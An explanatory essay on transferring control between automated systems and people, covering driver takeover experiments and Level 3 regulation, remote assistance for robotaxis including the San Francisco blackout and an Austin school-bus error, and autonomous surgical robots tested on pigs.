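Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, tested takeovers in a BMW driving simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h while 32 BMW employees did a visual task on a tablet or on a screen in the centre console. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed a crash in the lane. The alarm sounded when half of the drivers were five seconds from the crash and the other half were seven seconds away. A second group drove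 the same route manually and had no alarm.

| Average result | Five-second budget | Seven-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, drivers taking over | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual drivers | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds instead of five began to brake about one second later, so they used roughly half of the extra time to decide and kept the rest for the manoeuvre. Even with seven seconds, their peak acceleration, which shows how hard they braked or swerved, was about three times that of the manual drivers. In the five-second group, three drivers were so short of time that they stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

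Only a minority of drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, so this caused no collisions. If there had been a car in the blind spot, some of the drivers who didn't look might have hit it.

After exclusions, the experiment compared small groups of 15 and 13 drivers who took over with groups of five and eight who drove manually. Most participants were young. The difference in acceleration between the five- and seven-second groups was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for any particular time budget than for the finding that people drive worse when they return from another task.

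Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how much drivers vary in the time they take to resume control when nothing is urgent. In their simulator study, 26 people aged 20 to 52 took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). A car at that speed travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show* reports that people who were busy with another task took much longer to take over.

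The slowest person in the study may have seen no reason to hurry. But under Regulation 157, the car could already have stopped by the time that person took over. A car travelling at 70 mph that waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops after about 18 seconds in total.

A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or visual task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Because of this practice effect, experimental averages may understate how long drivers take on the road. Eriksson and Stanton's participants received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, while the owner of a Level 3 car might go for days without one.

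### Why the average is the wrong figure

Eriksson and Stanton advised designers to work from the range of takeover times instead of the average. In the BMW simulator, for example, drivers in the seven-second group first steered after 3.65 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would begin to steer after 6.3 seconds, 0.7 seconds before the crash. Liang and colleagues described a long tail of slow responses in their 2025 review, so such drivers are more common than they would be if response times followed a bell curve.

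A small share of slow drivers also adds up to a large number across a fleet. Suppose 10,000 cars each send two takeover requests a day, and drivers need more than ten seconds to respond to 1% of them. If every car begins to stop after ten seconds, this will happen 200 times a day on motorways. The average takeover time could be three seconds or five in this example, so the average alone is not enough to predict the number of stops.

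Takeover times also don't measure how well the driver understands the traffic around her. She can put her hands on the wheel without knowing whether the next lane is free. To find out, she has to check the mirrors for other vehicles and judge how fast they are moving.

Regulation 157 partly allows for this, since holding the wheel ends a request only if the system also classes the driver as attentive. But any one of three things counts as attentive: looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning her head towards the driving task. The drivers in the BMW simulator who changed lanes without a shoulder check could have passed this test. A camera can show where a driver is looking, but not whether she has noticed a motorcycle there.

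### From the simulator to the road

Researchers can stage a crash in a simulator that they couldn't stage on a motorway, but the simulator also changes how people behave. Volunteers know they can't be hurt, and they probably expect something to happen before the session ends. A commuter on her hundredth uneventful trip has much less reason to expect a request to take over, and she may be tired. But real danger could make her put her phone down faster than a volunteer trying to beat a score. These differences affect response times in opposite directions, so a designer can't correct simulator times by adding a fixed number of seconds.

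Gold and colleagues excluded four people because the accident had caught their attention and changed their reactions. This was sensible for a study of distracted drivers, but it means the results describe people who had stopped watching altogether. The researchers also warned that simulated accelerations may differ from real ones.

The crash scenario also differs from what Regulation 157 allows. At 120 km/h, a car five seconds from a wreck is 167 metres away, and braking at once at 4 metres per second squared would stop it in 139 metres. An approved car must brake to a stop by itself if necessary, whether or not the driver responds. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what happens when the automation fails to deal with the obstacle than to what happens after an ordinary request to take over.

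### Warnings and other design choices

A light on the dashboard can show the driver what to do and stay on as long as necessary, but she won't see it if she is looking at her phone. A sound reaches her wherever she is looking, unless she is deaf or has loud music on. Vibration works in a noisy car but carries little information, and she won't feel the steering wheel vibrate if she isn't touching it. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner with sound or vibration than with a visual signal alone. Regulation 157 therefore requires a combination of signals, which must include vibration after four seconds.

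A more insistent alarm might make drivers respond faster but not better. In the BMW simulator, drivers with less time reacted faster, but their reactions were generally worse. A frightening alarm could add the same kind of pressure. Under the regulation, manufacturers that use a flashing signal should make it flash slowly so that it doesn't alert the driver unreasonably.

Turning off the film on the car's own screen removes one distraction without reducing safety, but the driver may still be distracted by a phone, a book or a child sleeping on the back seat. Slowing the car during the request gives the driver more time before she reaches the problem, though the traffic behind also has to slow down.

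Planned exits are easier because they are known in advance. Under the table's assumptions, a car travelling at 130 km/h must make the request at least 524 metres before the exit to leave room to stop. A maker can give much more notice. One minute at that speed is about 2.2 kilometres, more than twice the distance the slowest driver in the Southampton study would have needed. But longer notice takes some of the driver's free time on every trip, and if the first notice comes too early, she may go back to her film and forget it.

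The car can also return steering to the driver gradually. Regulation 157 allows it to keep correcting her steering after she takes over, while it reduces its help. This should smooth the kind of jerky first movement seen in the simulator, but she may be unsure how much of the steering she is doing. The regulation doesn't allow the car to switch automatically to another system that keeps steering or controlling speed. If it did, a driver who felt the car holding its lane might think it was still driving itself.

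A car that stops by itself protects a driver who never responds, but it can endanger the people behind. Stopping in a live lane is especially dangerous where traffic is fast or visibility is poor. This is the reason to require an automatic lane change above 60 km/h, although the next lane may be full or the road may have no hard shoulder. In the fleet example, most of the 200 stops would be unnecessary, because the drivers would have taken over a few seconds later. The ten-second limit is a minimum, so a maker can let the car wait longer where it can continue safely. To do this, the car has to detect its limits from further away or be able to drive for longer after reaching them.

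### Who is the driver during a transition

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while an authorised self-driving feature is on. She doesn't commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator for how the car drives. She must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

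The person in the driver's seat keeps her legal protection after a takeover request until she takes control or the transition period ends, whichever happens first. From then on the law treats her as the driver, even if she hasn't touched the wheel. If the period were 10 seconds and she took 12, she would legally be the driver for the last two seconds, while the car was already braking by itself.

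This sets a definite moment when responsibility changes, though the user may not yet understand the traffic by then. The Act also requires an authorised car to deal safely with a user who fails to respond, so the company can't rely on an alarm alone. Parliament left much of the detail to later regulations.

Responsibility is simpler at Level 2. The introduction to UN Regulation No. 171 (published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database) explains that driver assistance supports drivers but does not replace them, so they always remain responsible for control.

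### Level 3 cars in 2026

Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for Level 3, in December 2021, and sold its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022. By late 2026 it had dropped the system from its two leading models, the revised S-Class and EQS. According to *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, on the Czech car site Auto.cz, the company cited weak demand and high production costs.

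Drivers could use Drive Pilot only in narrow conditions. The German version initially worked at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic and later reached 95 km/h. The American version worked at up to 40 mph, on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American owners bought the hardware and then paid $2,500 a year. A commuter who spent 20 minutes in suitable traffic on each of 230 working days would have paid about $33 per hour of looking away from the road, excluding the hardware. At five minutes a day, the figure would have been about $130 per hour. Mercedes had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the laser sensor, after Luminar failed to meet the terms.

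Mercedes now promotes MB.Drive Assist Pro, which helps in cities as well as on motorways. It can change lanes, turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. The company calls it "Level 2++", a grade that doesn't exist on SAE International's scale.

China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. Changan's model could drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, and the model from BAIC's Arcfox brand could do so at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. China's representative at a UN meeting in January 2026 described a national regulation based on the UN's draft for automated driving, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

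That draft became the global rules adopted in June 2026. They exist in two forms, because countries approve vehicles in different ways. One is a technical regulation that each country writes into its own law. The other, Regulation No. 185, lets countries recognise one another's approvals, and it was not yet in force in autumn 2026. The United Nations (2026) issued the official notice on 30 July, giving governments six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object by then. UN News had expected it to enter into force within about a month.

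The new rules separate systems that need a person to take over on request from those that don't, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company. The first kind of system must check that the person is ready before transferring control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. Under a British proposal for the official guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, such a system could hand over control when it reaches its limits and also when the police give it an instruction, for example to avoid a particular road.

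Regulation 157 sets fixed figures, such as the ten-second minimum. The new rules depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them. Makers must instead make a reasoned case that the system is safe and report how it performs in use. This could suit takeovers well, since records from real roads would include the tired and distracted drivers whom simulators miss. It also makes the approving authority's job more difficult, because a weak argument is harder to spot than a takeover request that lasts only eight seconds.

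### Whether to skip Level 3

*全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Mercedes plans to respond to Drive Pilot's poor sales by skipping Level 3. It cites the company's chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, who admitted that Drive Pilot had been of limited use. Mercedes is testing Level 4 robotaxis in Abu Dhabi with Momenta, a Chinese developer of self-driving software.

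Auto.cz describes a change of priorities rather than an end to Level 3. In June 2026 Georges Massing, who leads the development of assistance systems at Mercedes, said the company was not giving it up. Mercedes is working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h and more kinds of weather, and in October Burzer discussed this as a possible step in the next few years. These statements are specific enough to cast doubt on the Chinese report of a complete withdrawal, though the company has given no date.

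The argument for skipping Level 3 is that it is hard to make the handover safe while keeping the system useful. Drivers are most likely to take back control badly when they have been free to ignore the driving, which is the freedom they paid for. Makers can reduce the danger by limiting the system to slow traffic, but then drivers can seldom use it. A Level 4 car avoids the problem because it never needs the driver to take over for safety.

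Those who defend Level 3 within narrow limits can point out that in a slow traffic jam it matters much less whether the driver responds in three seconds or 25. A car travelling at 60 km/h that continues for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops within about 200 metres, compared with 524 metres at 130 km/h. It also has less than a quarter as much kinetic energy at the lower speed, and the vehicles behind it in a jam are moving slowly too.

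Skipping Level 3 would also leave drivers with automation that depends on them. Burzer doesn't expect Level 4 in privately owned Mercedes cars until after 2030. Until then, the alternative is a Level 2 system that covers more roads but needs the driver's constant attention, which drivers may not give.

Defenders of Level 3 have the better safety argument in traffic jams, but few buyers will pay thousands of dollars for a system that lets them read in a queue. The system would be far more useful at 130 km/h, but Regulation 157 requires a car that drives itself at that speed to be able to change lanes and stop without help. A maker that can do this reliably has already solved much of what Level 4 requires, and would need the driver mainly for stretches of road where the car has nowhere safe to stop.

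## Remote staff who answer vehicles' requests for help

A driverless robotaxi has nobody on board to take over, so when its software cannot determine with confidence how to proceed, it sends a question to a person in an office, who may be in another state or on another continent. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how they use these workers, and his office published the replies. Each company described its own practice but left out some of the information he had requested.

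### From a question to an answer

The vehicle normally starts the exchange. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the lorry company Aurora, says a driverless lorry might send a request when it meets an unusual road closure. Motional, which develops robotaxis, described how a car handles unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops and sends its view of the scene with a proposed plan. A remote agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it is safe.

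Motional's agents see through the car's outside cameras but not into the cabin. Agents at Zoox, another robotaxi company, see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and they also see the car's planned actions.

Waymo, the largest American operator, assigns each request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The easiest questions are whether anyone is in the car and whether it is clean, while a harder one might be how to get around an obstacle. Waymo says in its letter that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds". The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. After answering, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

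Waymo's agents don't supervise particular cars, so they can't be expected to notice a problem that a car has missed. The car decides when to use an agent's advice. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Agents also respond after crashes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph but hit a child who had run out from between two vehicles. The child had minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The braking was over too quickly for a remote worker to help.

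### Advice and low-speed remote driving

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can advise the car, change its path, or nudge it a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort, according to Tesla's letter, they may drive the car themselves to move it out of a bad position without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, although elsewhere in the letter Tesla says they can do so only from a standstill. The car then limits the speed to 10 mph.

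Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool for the rare case in which a car stops next to the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Only the US-based Event Response Team may move a stopped car this way, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). As of February 2026, the team had used the tool only in training.

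Under SAE International's definitions, Tesla's and Waymo's methods are more similar than the companies' descriptions suggest. Tesla's direct control is remote driving. Waymo's tool counts as assistance if the car still watches for obstacles, but as remote driving if the agent has to watch for them.

A remote driver's commands arrive late, and the delay is more dangerous at higher speeds. If sending the picture and the command takes 0.3 seconds in total, the car travels about 27 centimetres in that time at 2 mph, 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph. Tesla's speed limit makes a delayed command much less dangerous, though 1.3 metres is still enough to hit a pedestrian who steps in front of the car. Waymo's approach avoids most of this risk, but a car that rejects every suggestion may have to stay where it is until someone reaches it.

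### Latency and the figures the companies withheld

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. The figures below come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven replies. The companies supplied the figures, which are not independent measurements.

| Company | One-way latency |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
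| Waymo | 150 ms from American centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms from agent to car |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure given |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. That limit would probably be much higher, since the car does its own driving. Tesla's delay figure would be the most useful for judging safety, since it is the company that lets its staff drive remotely.

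Waymo is also the only one of the seven with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey objects to the distance, the licences and the security risk. The distance adds about a tenth of a second to each signal, which matters little when an answer takes several seconds. The objection about licences is stronger, since the answer to a question about a road sign or a school bus may depend on local law. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in American road rules.

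None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help. Waymo called the rate a trade secret and argued that a raw count would be a poor measure of its software, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility argued that the numbers could be misleading because companies count differently. Motional gave only the share of its remote interactions that involved unusual stationary obstacles, which fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now.

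The published staffing figures aren't enough to work out how often agents answer vehicles' requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time, 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or 3.5 per ride. The true number must be lower, but it could be one per ride or one per hundred rides. A regulator could resolve this by asking how many requests agents answered and for how many requests a car stood waiting in traffic.

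### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns. But the cars sometimes also sent a remote agent a request for confirmation before they crossed, a precaution from the early days of the service.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The cars' requests for help came in a spike and created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has not published the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of agents on duty.

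On an ordinary day, requests are largely unrelated. A delivery van blocks one street and a burst pipe closes another, so a busy period in one district is often offset by a quiet one elsewhere. Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, which works well for this kind of demand. In a blackout, hundreds of cars can request help with the same problem within a few minutes, so past averages are of little use.

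Before Waymo published its account, Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered some explanations that he labelled as speculation. The mobile network might have failed, the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or Waymo might have poorly managed requests that exceeded its staff's capacity. The last is closest to what Waymo later described. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car in the middle of a row before helping the one at the front, which has to move first.

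Smith also questions whether such cars are at Level 4. He thinks Level 3 is arguably more accurate if a car waiting for help pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for police and fire crews. Removing unnecessary requests is the easiest way to shorten a queue. Waymo has not disclosed how often its agents had corrected a car at a dark signal, so it is unclear whether these requests were unnecessary. If the agents almost always confirmed the car's plan, little is lost by having fewer requests. The change also applies only to power cuts, and the next surge in requests may come from a flood or an earthquake.

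### How many cars one person can serve

Researchers who study people in charge of several robots use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can serve:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to help it each time it needs attention. If each car drives for ten minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, one person can serve ten other cars while the first one drives, for a total of 11.

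Waymo's figures work out at about 43 vehicles per agent. If each request took 30 seconds and the whole fleet were on the road, each car would have to drive for about 21 minutes between requests that needed an answer. If a blackout cut that interval to five minutes and agents still took 30 seconds per request, the fan-out would fall to 11, and 70 agents could serve only 770 cars.

Delays build up quickly when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. A new request then waits about 4.3 minutes, which is about a thousand times as long as the signal delay from the Philippines. The example gives only a rough sense of scale, because the service time and arrival rate are assumptions and 70 is Waymo's staffing figure for February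 2026, not for the night of the blackout.

If new requests then dropped to 100 a minute, the agents would still need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog, because they would reduce it by only 40 requests a minute.

In practice, the queue would grow more slowly, because cars waiting for an answer send fewer new requests. Suppose the 200 requests a minute come from 1,000 cars that each need help after five minutes of driving. The queue stops growing when only 700 cars are driving, because together they send 140 requests a minute. Agents are helping another 70 cars, and the other 230 are waiting, each for about 1.6 minutes per request.

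But stopped cars also make later requests harder to answer. If the scenes become so complicated that each answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the agents can handle only 93 requests a minute. About 463 cars are then waiting for five minutes each, three times as long as with 30-second answers.

The company could hire more staff. It would need 100 agents to keep up with 200 requests a minute, and on most days the extra 30 would have little to do. Even normal demand would require some spare staff, because requests arrive unevenly and a team that is always busy cannot catch up.

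The company could also take cars off the road. Zoox tracks how busy its agents are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. In the example, taking 230 cars out of service would leave the 770 that the agents can serve. As many cars would be idle as before, but they would be parked where the company chose instead of stopped in junctions. This is the better plan for a rare emergency, if the company acts before the streets are full.

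Each car still needs a fallback for when no answer comes. Aurora requires its lorries to remain safe if an agent never responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. A car at a city junction has fewer options, so it should ask for help on the approach, while it can still stop at the kerb. If hundreds of cars stop at once, there may not be enough kerb space. A car that can treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop should then do so after a short wait, because proceeding cautiously is likely to be safer than blocking an ambulance.

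### A wrong answer in Austin

The staff in San Francisco answered too slowly, whereas an agent in Austin, Texas, answered in time but gave the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the Austin event from video.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were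 still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the agent's mistake did not make the Waymo car behave unusually for that road. But the car had already stopped, and it would probably have stayed there if it had not requested help or the agent had taken longer to reply.

The board has not established why the agent answered "No". The usual complaints about remote assistance don't fit this case. The agent was in the United States, and the bus had its signals on throughout, so a delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain the answer. The pictures may have been poor, or the agent may have hurried, since Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness.

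A software fault had earlier caused similar violations. Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arms, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The software could classify the car as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and needing to move, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and filed the recall in December. The agent's mistake in January came after that update and had a different cause.

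Waymo has since reported further improvements in how its cars behave around school buses, and no citations since March 2026. It has not said publicly whether the cars still send this question to agents. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software repair had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The transportation safety board had not published a final report by September. In January it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so its conclusions may come in early 2027.

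### When a car should doubt the answer

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, but his report cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. The assurance is more believable when the car's sensors can detect the danger, as when an agent suggests a path through a parked van. In Austin, the car had asked about what it was unsure of, and the answer removed its reason for waiting. The road ahead may well have been clear, in which case a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong.

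The car could instead have combined the agent's answer with its own estimate. In an invented example, the car estimates from its camera data that there is a 95% chance the signals are active, and agents get this question wrong 2% of the time. In 10,000 such stops, the signals would be active in 9,500, and agents would wrongly answer "No" in 190 of those. They would correctly answer "No" in 490 of the other 500. So 190 of the 680 "No" answers, or 28%, would be wrong, even though only 2% of all answers are wrong.

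At those odds, the car should stay where it is or ask a second agent. If the second agent also answered "No" and made mistakes independently of the first, the chance of active signals would fall below 1%. But two agents looking at the same blurred picture are not independent, so the second should get a new view.

If an agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits a little longer behind or opposite a bus, but a wrong "No" could kill a child. The car can therefore accept a single "Yes" and require more evidence for a "No". Better still, it could wait until its own sensors show that the stop arms have folded in or the bus has driven off, and ask for help only if that takes unusually long.

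The wording of the question also matters. Waymo's prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have referred to either. If agents instead had to confirm that the lights were off and both arms were folded in, they would have to check each one before the car could leave.

These safeguards take up agents' time. A second opinion on every request would halve the number of requests that 70 agents could answer, so companies need to reserve it for the few questions where a wrong answer could injure someone and skip it for questions such as whether a car is clean.

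### Proposed rules and the companies' defence

Waymo defends remote assistance as an extra layer of safety. Its cars often ask for more context even when they could proceed with confidence, and they keep control of the driving throughout. The company says an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed the programme in 2025 and found that it followed industry best practice. Waymo also reports that over the first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas.

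That crash rate is a reasonable answer to the charge that remote help makes the cars unsafe, since it covers the cars and their remote staff together. But it comes from the company, and it doesn't count the time a stalled car holds up a fire engine. It also doesn't show how the service would perform with the same staff and a much larger fleet.

Markey's position is milder than his report's title suggests. In March, when he asked NHTSA to investigate the industry, Markey (2026) conceded that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He objects to the lack of common standards and public data. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey promised a bill with rules on where agents work, their qualifications, latency and reporting. He has also introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report more about where their automated systems fall short.

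Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in July 2026, after further trouble with Waymo cars in San Francisco. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reports that the cars had stalled, run out of charge and needed towing, most notably on the Fourth of July. Mullin's bill would have NHTSA set minimum standards for how these vehicles interact with emergency crews. It would also give officials a 24-hour hotline to the companies and a way to issue "geofence notices" that tell cars to avoid an area, according to Truck News' *Bill would task NHTSA with creating safety standards for AVs*.

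California's legislature has considered a bill, SB 1246, that would set requirements for remote assistants, technicians who attend incidents in person, and emergency procedures, with civil penalties for violations (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1246*, 2026).

Limits on latency or overseas staff would probably not have prevented either failure. In San Francisco, requests waited for a free agent, and a faster connection would not have made one available. The agent in the Austin case was already in the United States, in Michigan. Mullin's geofence notices could have kept cars out of the blacked-out districts if the city had issued them early and the companies had acted on them at once.

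A useful standard for remote assistance would require each company to show what its cars do when requests rise to several times the normal rate, and how long they stay stopped in a traffic lane before using their fallback. It would also require each company to identify the questions where one wrong answer could injure someone, and to show how the car checks those answers. A company could demonstrate most of this to a regulator in a simulation or drill, without publishing the request rates it regards as trade secrets.

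## Handing back control in surgery and automatic drug delivery

A robotaxi can usually stand still while it waits for an answer, even if it blocks the street, but a surgical robot that has just cut an artery has no equally safe way to wait. Stopping a drug pump does not stop the effects of the drug it has already delivered.

### After the machine stops

Suppose a cut artery loses 100 millilitres of blood a minute. An adult with five litres of blood would take about seven and a half minutes to lose 15% of it, but the blood might cover the camera's view within seconds. A surgeon who takes over after that has to find the artery before she can close it, so the delay also makes her task longer.

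When a drug pump stops, the danger depends on how quickly the drug wears off. Noradrenaline, which doctors use to raise dangerously low blood pressure, wears off within minutes, so a patient's pressure can collapse soon after the pump stops. Rapid-acting insulin works for several hours, so a person wearing an insulin pump runs short much more slowly after it stops.

### STAR's stitches in pig bowels

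The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two ends of bowel together. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, tested it on artificial bowel and then, through small openings in the abdomen, on four live pigs.

STAR's cameras tracked fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue. When the bowel lay still between breaths, the program generated two stitching plans, one with even spacing and one with extra stitches at the corners. It discarded any plan that would make the tool collide with the tissue. The operator chose a plan, and STAR then placed a stitch, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight.

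After each stitch, STAR scanned the bowel again. If the tissue had moved by more than 3 mm, it prompted the operator to start and approve a new plan. STAR could not detect when a stitch had missed one of the two layers, so the operator had to notice the miss, shift the tool by a few millimetres and repeat the stitch. In the live pigs, the operator also adjusted the robot's starting position and approved the firing of the needle.

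STAR placed 86 stitches in the pigs, and the operator made 29 manual adjustments. On artificial bowel, the operator had made 20 adjustments in 118 stitches, so the rate doubled in living animals, where swelling and extra tissue movement interfered. Surgeons also reposition their needles, and the one who sewed a fifth pig's bowel by hand did so nine times in 21 stitches. The surgeon took 26 minutes, while STAR took an average of 62, including about ten for supervision and more than eight for planning.

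All four pigs survived the planned week, and their wounds healed much like the fifth pig's. In pressure tests, two of STAR's joins and the surgeon's held at 1.2 psi, the highest pressure tested, but STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons at preventing leaks, but four joins and a single comparison are weak evidence for that.

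STAR's handovers are well timed because they come between stitches, when the needle is out of the tissue. The bowel is still open, but the operator has time to study a new plan.

### SRT-H's gallbladders

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a robot a more varied job with fewer approvals. Their system learned from recordings of people operating a da Vinci robot by remote control. It clips and cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery, the two tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body.

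The work consists of 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on the first tube and cuts it, then does the same with the second tube, returning to a starting position after every clip or cut. One program plans and another moves the arms. Every three seconds, the planner uses the latest camera images to output the next task, a flag for whether something has gone wrong, and a correction such as "move the right gripper away from me". If the flag is on, the second program carries out the correction instead of the task.

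To teach the robot to recover from mistakes, the researchers deliberately set up errors, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how a person corrected them. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the system correcting a clip applier that had closed in on both tubes instead of one.

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on eight pig gallbladders it had not encountered in training. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. The robot still paused for people to load clips and change tools, and it was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI.

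Eight successes out of eight are also weaker evidence of reliability than a 100% success rate might seem. A robot that succeeded only 69% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The planner's flag was right 95% of the time in testing, which at 20 decisions a minute would mean about one wrong flag a minute. Most of these errors probably do little harm on a still organ, because the next decision comes three seconds later, but three seconds is long enough to cut the wrong tube if the scissors are already around it.

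### From pig organs to patients

The gallbladders were outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *ImitateCholec* that people separated the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue before the training recordings, and that a clamp kept bile from leaking. The team excluded about 10% of organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. Surgeons can't exclude patients with such anatomy, and may not discover it until the operation is under way.

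Neither STAR nor SRT-H appears to have operated on a patient by October 2026. For *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, Vasey, Lippert and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2022 and found 129 studies of AI for use during robotic operations. Four involved live pigs and none involved people. But robots already treat patients with considerable autonomy where the target stays still. CyberKnife, for example, aims radiation at tumours in the brain and spine under human supervision.

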